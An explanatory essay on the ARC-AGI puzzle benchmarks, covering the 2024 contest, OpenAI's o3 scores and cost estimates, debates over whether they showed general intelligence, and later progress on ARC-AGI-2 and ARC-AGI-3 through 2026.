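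Teams also trained their models beforehand on artificial puzzles. One collection had 400,000, and a program by Michael Hodel could produce endless new versions of the 400 public training tasks. A team called the ARChitects used a model with 8 billion parameters. To test its answers, the team altered each puzzle in ways that should not affect the solution and preferred answers that stayed the same.

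Chollet and colleagues report that no model that predicted grids directly with fixed weights had scored above 11 percent. With test-time training, MindsAI raised its score on the private set from 33 percent to 46 percent by September and 55.5 percent by the end of the contest on November 10. The ARChitects scored 53.5 percent but took first place and $25,000 because MindsAI chose not to publish its code. No team won the grand prize, although 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries.

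Researchers at Cornell University trained the same kind of model on the same data either to predict grids directly or to write programs, and the two methods solved noticeably different puzzles. Each method alone reached about 40 percent at best, so most of the top entries combined them. A team from MIT and Cornell did this on the public leaderboard.

| System | Main method | Private | Semi-private | Public evaluation |
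|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Test-time training | 55.5% | – | – |
| ARChitects | Test-time training | 53.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Berman | Evolved programs | – | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| MIT and Cornell | Test-time training and programs | – | 47.5% | 62.8% |
| Greenblatt | Sampled programs | – | 43% | 42% |
| icecuber (2020) | Brute-force search | 20% | 17% | 39% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | Direct answer | – | 18% | 21% |
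| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct answer | – | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | – | 5% | 9% |

The organizers considered a system overfit, meaning too closely adapted to the published tasks, if its public and semi-private scores differed by more than ten points. By that rule, the MIT and Cornell system and icecuber's were both overfit. But the organizers also suspected that the public tasks were easier, which may explain part of the gap.

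Chollet and Knoop had asked for systems that learn during the test, and test-time training literally does this. But MindsAI had been using it since 2023, before Chollet and Knoop announced that progress had stalled, and it works by adjusting a language model. They were right that simply prompting the models of early 2024 would not solve the puzzles. If they also meant that language models were the wrong place to start, the contest provided little evidence for that view. The exception was an entry that used only brute-force search and scored 40 percent, tying for second place among the prizewinners.

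In early December ARC Prize (2024) announced the winners and called the unclaimed prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Chollet and colleagues had already suggested that massive computation might not be necessary, because the best scores on the two leaderboards were almost the same even though one allowed a thousand times as much computation.

### OpenAI's o3

About two weeks later, on December 20, OpenAI presented o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported the organizers' own test results. At OpenAI's request, they tested the model at two settings. It made six attempts, or samples, at each task at the lower setting and 1,024 at the higher one. The amount of text a model processes is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

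| Set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 |
| Public evaluation | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million |

OpenAI's best earlier model, o1, had reached 32 percent on the semi-private set, and GPT-4o had reached 5 percent. Berman's record had lasted two weeks, according to *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*.

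The lower setting cost less than $10,000 to run, so its 75.7 percent took first place on the public leaderboard. The higher setting used about 172 times as much computation, and ARC Prize reported its 87.5 percent without ranking it. Neither run could win the grand prize, which required 85 percent on the private set, within the contest's limits and with published code. o3 ran on OpenAI's own computers and was not public. Its 87.5 percent was on the semi-private set, which has only 100 tasks, so the score is not clearly above the target. The 91.5 percent on 400 public tasks makes it more likely that o3 had reached 85 percent, though those tasks may be easier.

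OpenAI did not explain how o3 worked. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning, each describing in words how to solve the puzzle, while a second model judged which were promising. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, thought this sounded like a brute-force chess computer. If Chollet was right, o3 worked something like Greenblatt's system but lacked its most useful check, which was to run each Python program on the examples and see whether it worked. Software can't run a description in English, so a model has to judge it and may get it wrong.

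Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and said that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computation. He took this as confirmation that progress depended on new ideas. Greenblatt's prediction that scale would solve the benchmark also looks fairly good, depending on what one counts as scale. The new training method accounts for most of the rise from GPT-4o's 5 percent to o3's 75.7 percent. More computation then took the same model from 75.7 to 87.5 percent, past the 85 percent mark.

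The gain was small relative to the extra computation. A factor of 172 is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added an average of 1.6 points on the semi-private set. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticized OpenAI for presenting such results on charts with a logarithmic scale for computation, where every step to the right multiplies the amount used. A steadily rising line on such a chart can look like healthy progress even if the computation required is growing exponentially, and brute force produces a similar line. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force but thought that OpenAI's figures gave little evidence of it.

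### What the o3 runs cost

Published cost estimates for the 1,024-sample run range from about $3,000 to more than $30,000 per puzzle. They differ mostly because OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by another model's price, and it twice changed which model it used.

| Estimate from | Price per million tokens | Semi-private task, 6 samples | Semi-private task, 1,024 samples |
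|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 (the price of o1) | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $600 (the price of o1-pro) | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 (the price of o3-pro) | $27 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize at first left out the cost of the larger run, but readers could estimate it from the 172-fold difference in computation. Willison multiplied the smaller run's $6,677 cost on the public tasks by 172 and got $1,148,444. That is probably too high, because the larger run used only about 86 times as many tokens on those tasks, which would put its cost at about $570,000.

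In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Knoop told TechCrunch, in a story reprinted as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, that o1-pro was a closer match because of how much computation it used, but was "still a proxy". The new estimate was $30,000 per puzzle, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the organizers' paper on their next benchmark, gave $20,000 instead, which doesn't fit the token count or the factor of 172 very well and may just be a loose estimate.

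Ord (2025) was amused by the change. Many people had responded to his complaints about o3's cost by saying that the price would soon fall, but three months later it had risen tenfold. At the o1-pro price, even the smaller run would have cost about $20,000 on the semi-private tasks, exceeding the $10,000 limit under which it had qualified.

The current estimate uses the price of o3-pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025. This estimate is the most reasonable of the three because o3-pro is the model most closely related to the one tested. ARC Prize's table still lists the smaller run on the public set at $167 per task, based on o1-pro's price; at o3-pro's price, it would be about $22. All these figures reflect what a customer might have paid, and OpenAI has not published its own computing costs. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, and Futurism put o1's cost at less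 than $4.

### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI never released the record-setting model that ARC Prize tested, now called o3-preview. It confirmed that the o3 it released on April 16, 2025 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41 percent on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium.

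At the medium setting, o3 returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60 percent. At the high setting, the model answered 37 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score because o3 usually returned answers to the easier puzzles first.

Several differences could explain the drop from 75.7 percent. OpenAI gave the released model less computation for each answer, tuned it for chat and other products, and added the ability to process images. It had also trained o3-preview on 75 percent of the public training tasks, but did not directly train the released model on ARC-AGI. Because all of this changed at once, the retest can't show how much any single change mattered, including the training on the puzzles. Still, at 53 percent, the released model did about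 as well as Berman's elaborate system, and anyone could buy and use it without special software.

### The same score in 2026

Commercial models have since passed o3-preview's best score at a fraction of the price. In December 2025 ARC Prize measured 90.5 percent on the semi-private set for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task, about 1/390 of its estimate for the larger o3 run. Two months later Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at 52 cents per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent in July 2026, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

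Fifty-two cents is about a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people to solve a puzzle. The larger o3 run cost between 6,500 and 66,000 times 52 cents per task, depending on which of the three estimates one accepts.

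## Did o3's score show general intelligence?

On the day of the announcement, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's report on the test that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that he did not think o3 was AGI yet. But he was far more impressed than his remarks that summer would have suggested. He described earlier language models as stores of millions of small programs learned from human writing. In his account, a prompt makes the model retrieve and run a suitable program, so it can be highly skilled at familiar tasks and still fail at unfamiliar ones. He thought o3 could combine such programs into a new one for a task it had not seen before.

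He didn't call o3 AGI, mainly because it still failed some very easy tasks. At the higher setting it missed 34 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and ARC Prize published three of them. In one that Willison describes, the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crosses. Most adults would work this out quickly, but o3 got it wrong with 1,024 samples.

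o3's failures on easy puzzles are weaker evidence against general intelligence than they seem, since the average online worker failed about 40 percent of the same puzzles with two attempts at each. Some of o3's failures were also slips. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, the AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar found several cases where o3's answer clearly followed the right idea but skipped a row or had the wrong grid size. The failures do support Chollet's narrower point that the puzzles that are hard for o3 differ from those that are hard for people.

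Chollet also wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion covers every possible task, so a single new puzzle can show that a system falls short, however many tests it has already passed.

### Had o3 practiced for the test?

OpenAI had trained o3 on 75 percent of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. Marcus complained in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* that OpenAI's presentation had left this unclear, so many viewers would have thought that o3 took the test as a person would, with only the few examples in each puzzle. Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had hoped that systems close to AGI would no longer need training on a particular task.

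Marcus also objected to the charts because they left out competing systems, which made the jump look bigger. The score on the semi-private set rose by 44 points from o1 to the lower o3 setting, but Berman's system had already scored halfway between the two.

The organizers saw nothing improper in the training. Chollet replied that the public training set exists to be trained on, and an OpenAI employee said that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data. The hidden puzzles follow different rules, so the published ones can teach a system the format and the kinds of ideas involved but not the answers. Some contest entrants had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles and still scored much lower. Marcus accepted that the run was legitimate under the rules.

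His stronger complaint was about comparing o3 with people, who need no such practice. Chollet's definition of intelligence supports him, because it divides skill by experience. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). She had liked the benchmark for its assumptions that a solver should need hardly any training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each, and little computation. She thought the winning methods of 2024 had violated all three. o3 violated at least the first and third.

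The obvious experiment was to test a version of the same model that hadn't been trained on the 300 puzzles. Nobody did this, though Chollet publicly agreed, according to Marcus, that it would have been best. The closest comparison is the released o3, which still scored 53 percent without direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize thought its training data probably included some of them anyway, since they are widely available online.

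Later models score above 90 percent, and a small experiment suggests that part of this comes from familiarity with the format. In an appendix to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Mitchell's group replaced the ten digits that stand for colors with ten arbitrary symbols, such as "?" for 1 and "@" for 3, leaving the puzzles themselves unchanged. With medium reasoning effort and one attempt per puzzle, GPT-5.2's score on the public evaluation set fell from 77.2 to 63.2 percent, and from 80.8 to 67.1 percent in a second run.

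The group concluded that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. That is probably right, though rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process, because it can split them less regularly than rows of digits. The model kept most of its ability despite the change. Online workers, who saw the puzzles as colored pictures, had averaged 47.8 percent on the first attempt.

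### Could trial and error explain it?

A month after the announcement, Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argued that "OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI", as their subtitle puts it. They worked at Lab42, the Swiss institute that had hosted the 2022 and 2023 contests. Their argument relies on two unusual features of the puzzles:

- Every rule is a combination of operations from a small, finite set, such as recoloring or mirroring. A solver therefore never has to work out how to represent the problem, which is often the hardest part of solving one.
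- A solver can check a rule on the example grids before it answers. It can therefore try out as many combinations as its computing budget allows.

Most problems outside such puzzles lack one or both features. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try a thousand ways of taking a corner. A robot could rehearse in a simulation, but only if its programmers already know enough about the situation to simulate it. Pfister and Jud concluded that o3 had succeeded through stored knowledge and an expensive search. They wanted a benchmark that would put a system into a series of unfamiliar simulated worlds, once each. The system might control a robot that builds housing on Mars in one world and an alien body on a gas planet with four spatial dimensions in another.

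They were right about the puzzles, as icecuber's brute-force search and Greenblatt's thousands of programs had already shown. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, adds that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks take only one or two reasoning steps, which keeps the number of combinations manageable.

Their account of o3 is less certain because it relies on Chollet's guess that the model searched through possible chains of reasoning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that o1 and o3 might each be a single language model writing out its reasoning, with no separate search. Mitchell understood the samples as independent attempts at the same puzzle, with o3 submitting the most common answer, which is different from trying rules until one works. If a model finds the right answer in 30 percent of its attempts and its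 wrong answers are all different, it submits the right answer. If it finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts but makes the same mistake ten times, it submits the mistake, and more attempts do not help.

o3 scored 75.7 percent with six samples, too few to count as massive trial and error by themselves. But each sample was about 55,000 tokens, about as long as a short novel, so o3 could have tried and dropped many rules within one. Mitchell first called the method brute force but later preferred "heuristic search", because a trained network selects which possibilities to explore. Pfister and Jud's description fits later models less well. GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly higher than o3 at 1/390 of the cost, and Vahdati and colleagues attribute the saving largely to running fewer attempts in parallel.

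The best evidence for Pfister and Jud's view of the benchmark came from ARC Prize, the contest's organizer. Its report on o3 disclosed that a large ensemble, which combined the answers of many low-compute contest entries, could reach 81 percent on the private set, although no single entry had scored above 55.5 percent. The 81 percent probably counts a puzzle as solved if any of the entries solved it, as ARC Prize's 49 percent for the 2020 entries did. If so, a real program allowed only two answers per puzzle would score lower, because it would have to choose among the entries' answers.

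Even so, these specialized programs, built for this contest, had between them solved 81 percent of the hidden puzzles, four points short of the 85 percent target. Nobody would call any of them generally intelligent. A system could therefore come close to the target by having many narrow methods and choosing well among them, so a score in that region is poor evidence of generality. ARC Prize described the benchmark as "now saturating".

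### Could the older models read the grids?

Part of the gap between GPT-4o's 5 percent and o3's 75.7 percent may come from o3 handling large grids better, even though the scores seem to show that o3 can reason about new puzzles and GPT-4o can't.

Bober-Irizar sorted the public evaluation puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells, whereas o3 could handle up to perhaps 4,096. Most of the puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model whose limit rises past that size will gain many points at once, even if its reasoning has improved only modestly. In the New York University data, people found large grids no harder than small ones. o3 did better than the average participant on small puzzles but worse on the largest.

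Large puzzles might require more reasoning, so Bober-Irizar enlarged some puzzles without changing their rules, by duplicating every row and column. He used 39 puzzles that o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, had solved at the first try. It solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of that drop could be luck, since the model's answers vary between runs. But the 39 were the puzzles it solved again from a list of 57 it had solved before, a repeat rate of 68 percent. At that rate, it should have solved about 27 of the 39 again.

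The reason is probably the text format. A language model receives a grid row by row, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. Bober-Irizar had earlier found that letting models also read the grids column by column could as much as double their scores. Large grids also require longer answers with no mistakes, so we can't tell from the enlarged puzzles whether o1-mini misread the input or made an error in the output.

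Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated perception from reasoning more directly, using pictures. In the first stage, a model described each picture in words without seeing the others, so it could not yet look for the rule. In the second, a model tried to solve the puzzle using both the descriptions and the pictures, and did much better than with the pictures alone. A weak model that received a strong model's descriptions did nearly as well as the strong model on its own. Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80 percent of the failures to errors of perception.

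The experimenters used three similar collections of puzzles rather than ARC-AGI-1 itself, whose official tests use text. Their split between seeing and reasoning is also debatable. In the first stage, they instructed the model to look for objects, colors and shapes, and recognizing objects is part of the core knowledge that Chollet wanted his puzzles to draw on. A defender of the benchmark could argue that the experimenters had supplied some of the intelligence the model lacked.

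Still, the two analyses together make it likely that ARC-AGI-1 understated the older models' reasoning and made the leap to o3 look larger than it was. Bober-Irizar drew both conclusions but did not settle whether the benchmark or the models were at fault. One reason to fault the models is that it is fair to expect a general intelligence to handle a bigger grid.

### Right answers from unintended rules

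In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, first released in 2025, Mitchell's group asked models to state the rule along with the answer, to find out which rules lie behind correct grids. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles that some of them had designed earlier. It has 480 test grids built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". They tested the released o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers classified each rule by hand as the intended one, an unintended one that still fits all the examples, or a wrong one. When four of them classified the same rules separately, any two agreed about 85 percent of the time.

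In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stands for each color, and removed the first two. This rule fits every example only because of how the colors are numbered, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the color in the middle. Claude instead took the colors that appeared least often and chose the one with the second smallest number, which happened to be right.

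The next table shows the results when the models received the grids as text and could run Python code. The human answers come from an earlier study in which online participants saw pictures. Both the models and the human participants had one attempt.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
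| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The four columns on the right break down only the correct grids. About 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's. The human figure is uncertain because many of the participants' rules were too vague to classify. If all the vague rules were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26 percent, close to o3's. That is unlikely, since paid online workers may have written vaguely only because they were in a hurry. People also wrote more about shapes and objects, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values, which supports the group's conclusion that people and models approached the puzzles differently.

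A model might state a rule other than the one it used, but the group found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90 percent of the cases they examined. Another objection is that people might take the same shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, which nobody has tested. The group replied that others had used high scores on this text format to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the scores alone do not support the claim.

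An unintended rule can still be a good one, and reasoning unlike a human's can still be general. It matters more whether the rule works on a new grid. The group also classified the rules behind o3's incorrect grids, so its figures give a rough success rate for each kind of rule. o3's grid was correct about 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit the examples. This comparison is a little unfair to o3, since the answer key follows the designers' rule. But a person who saw the pictures would rarely choose a rule about color numbers, and o3 lost many points by using such rules.

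By the same figures, shortcuts can explain only part of o3's score. It produced both the correct grid and the intended rule on 55 percent of all test grids. When the puzzles were given as pictures instead of text, accuracy understated the model's grasp of them, because o3 stated the intended rule 40 percent of the time but produced the correct grid only 29 percent of the time.

The group did not test the record-setting preview of o3 or the highest reasoning settings, and all three models are now old. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models whose weights anyone can download. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of the usual one to three, so that a lucky shortcut would be more likely to fail on at least one. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right, but every model got all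 ten right in less than 24 percent of the puzzles.

Carelessness could produce nearly the same numbers as shortcuts. Suppose a model finds the true rule in 70 percent of puzzles and then fills in each grid correctly nine times out of ten. It gets 63 percent of the grids right, but all ten right in only 0.7 × 0.9^10, or about 24 percent, of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, produced similar internal patterns even when their rules and layouts were very different. The models therefore seem to have formed some real abstractions, although these corresponded more to operations than to concepts such as "inside and outside".

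### What the score refuted

Chollet and Knoop said in June 2024 that language models could not produce new reasoning. o3 then solved three-quarters of a set of puzzles that OpenAI had not published or trained on, using six samples per puzzle. None of the objections to this result makes the earlier claim defensible. Training on 300 other puzzles could not have taught o3 the new rules, a vote among samples works only if the model often finds the right answer, and shortcuts account for a minority of correct answers. If older models had trouble mainly with large grids, the claim was already too strong before o3.

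Chollet could reply that o3 was not the kind of system he had criticized. He wrote that its improvement "proves that architecture is everything", and models that answered immediately had failed. This defense is weaker if Lambert was right that o3 was a single language model trained to reason at length. Either way, OpenAI built o3 on a language model, the approach Chollet had called a dead end.

The score was much weaker evidence that o3 was general, because every puzzle was a colored grid with one correct answer. Brenden Lake, a New York University researcher who had helped test people on the puzzles, objected to the name ARC-AGI, and Marcus pointed out that the test does not measure factual accuracy or everyday common sense. o3's results in other fields, such as on FrontierMath's mathematics problems, were better evidence of its breadth. Chollet later wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero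 fluid intelligence" but gives little indication of how much a system has.

In 2025 the researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau showed that the puzzles require little breadth of ability. According to Vahdati and colleagues, her Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the ARChitects' model. It works on a grid puzzle by repeatedly revising its answer, and it cannot read or write sentences.

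## How did the harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, fare?

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after OpenAI announced o3, and ARC-AGI-3 a year later. Leading models scored close to zero on both at first. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and, with software suited to it, 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

### Longer puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of colored grids as ARC-AGI-1 and allows two attempts. The organizers removed every evaluation task that programs in the 2020 contest had solved by brute force and wrote new tasks that take more steps. Each extra step multiplies the number of combinations a search program has to try.

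The new tasks also require more interpretation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the next version, describes ARC-AGI-2 tasks as combining several steps, rules applied in sequence, and symbols that stand for something. For example, a key in one corner of the grid may show which color to give a shape with two holes, and the solver has to recognize it as a key.

More than 400 people without training tried the candidate tasks in live sessions. The organizers kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. They later reported that people need about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 task and 30 for one from ARC-AGI-1, so ARC Prize (2025) was generous in saying that ARC-AGI-2 had "the same relative ease for humans" as its predecessor.

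When ARC-AGI-2 launched, language models that answered immediately scored 0 percent, and reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored under 4 percent. Search was much less effective than it had been on ARC-AGI-1, but it still solved some tasks. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, at a cost of about $0.000035 per task. On ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, icecuber's older and simpler search had solved 39 percent.

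### Refinement loops and the rise to 91 percent

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams, about as many as the year before. They used similar methods but scored much lower. A team from Nvidia called NVARC won with 24 percent on the private set. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on artificial puzzles, then trained it further on each test puzzle. The ARChitects and MindsAI, which had both passed 50 percent on ARC-AGI-1, came next with 16.5 and 12.6 percent, according to ARC Prize.

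*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) called the refinement loop the defining theme of 2025. In a refinement loop, a system attempts a puzzle, then repeatedly revises its attempt using feedback, such as which example grids it got wrong.

Greenblatt and Berman had already built such loops in 2024 to correct programs. Test-time training also counts as one because it refines a model's weights, and so does Jolicoeur-Martineau's tiny network because it refines a draft answer. Her paper won the 2025 best paper prize, although the network scored only about 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, the startup Poetiq put a loop around a commercial model, GPT-5.2, and reached 75 percent for under $8 per task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) puts this about 15 points above the previous best. But Poetiq used the public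 tasks, which are weaker evidence than hidden ones.

Within a few months, commercial models no longer needed an outside loop to do well, perhaps because a reasoning model can propose, check and revise a rule before it answers. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and 92.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and 90.4 percent for Claude Opus 5 in July.

Contest entrants, who still had to work offline on limited hardware, caught up by the end of the year. ARC Prize (2026) had promised the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize to the best open-source entry regardless of its score, since this was the contest's last year. The guarantee was not needed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 4 results, four teams passed 85 percent on the private set, and Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent. This was the first ARC-AGI grand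 prize ever awarded, according to *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026).

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-ranking entry, which scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model. The model has 176 billion parameters, so Frieder removed parts of it and stored much of the rest in three bits per number to make it run on four graphics processors. Several agents, each a separate session of the model with its own workspace, write programs for a puzzle and test them. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

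Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. But the 2025 winner had used a model with 4 billion parameters, and much better open models probably explain a good part of the rise from 24 to 91 percent.

### Practicing on puzzles that nobody has published

The hidden tasks stayed secret, so models could not have memorized the answers, but the organizers think a new kind of contamination affected both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, and check the solutions with a program. The developer can then improve the model by training it on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, most hidden tasks will closely resemble ones the model has practiced, so it has much less to work out during the test.

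Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received grids of digits and a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the color each digit stood for. Its reasoning still used the benchmark's color code, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

Because the code is arbitrary, this is strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material. But the model could have learned the code from the many web pages about the benchmark that include it, so this is only weak evidence that it practiced on millions of puzzles, and it doesn't show how much any practice raised the score. The experiment by Mitchell's group gives a better idea of the size of the effect. When unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits, GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 but kept most of its score.

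The organizers did not claim that companies had done this deliberately. They concluded that hidden tasks would have to differ in kind from the published ones, and they designed ARC-AGI-3 accordingly.

### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 task is a small video game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, which objects matter or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

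In the game code-named s5i5, for instance, some cells are controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate colored mechanisms. A player must discover by clicking that these cells do something, work out which control affects which mechanism, guess what arrangement would complete the level, and plan a sequence of moves to reach it. Another game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers used no letters, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green for "go". They assumed only core knowledge, which in this version includes simple physics, such as gravity and bouncing, and the idea that some objects pursue goals.

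The designers also tested whether two games were too similar. If one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games probably shared too much. To guard against lucky guessing, the designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for introductory levels.

ARC Prize published only 25 of the games. The semi-private and private sets have 55 each. These hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the puzzles.

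### Scoring by the number of moves

For each level that an AI completes, the score compares its number of moves with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline / AI's moves)².

If the baseline is 20 moves and the AI takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25 percent. An AI that takes 100 moves scores 4 percent, and the organizers stop it there because they allow only five times the baseline. They square the ratio to penalize systems that try everything until something works. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score.

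An AI that needs fewer moves than the baseline can score up to 115 percent on a level, which can offset a lower score on another level, but its score for the whole game is capped at 100 percent. (The paper's printed formula caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132 percent on a level, but its explanation gives 115.) Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an AI completes the first three levels with twice the baseline number of moves and then gets stuck, it scores 25 percent on each of those levels and (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25 percent, or 10 percent, for the game. With the baseline number of moves on those three levels, it would have scored 40 percent for the game.

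A middling total is therefore hard to interpret without the results for each game. An AI could score 25 percent by completing every game in twice as many moves as people need, or by matching people on a quarter of the games and failing the rest completely.

The baseline comes from tests at a center in San Francisco. In total, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes, and participants got through about nine games per session. The organizers excluded people who clicked through the games with little effort.

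Ten people tried each candidate game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize bases its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games on this standard. Six or more people completed many of the games. But as with ARC-AGI-1, a game that most people fail could easily qualify. If each person has a 30 percent chance of completing a game, at least two out of ten will succeed about 85 percent of the time.

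The organizers set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among the people who completed it. This excludes people who got stuck, so an ordinary tester would score well below 100 percent overall. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

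### From under 1 percent to 30

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent on the semi-private set, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok-4.20 0.1. Much simpler programs had done better on an early version. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, a small neural network that learned which moves would change the screen scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. It explored widely and won levels mostly by chance, a kind of success the organizers wanted their scoring to discourage.

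Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose rapidly within months. Opus 4.8 set a new high of 1.5 percent in June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent two weeks later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that AI models had by then completed six of the 25 public games.

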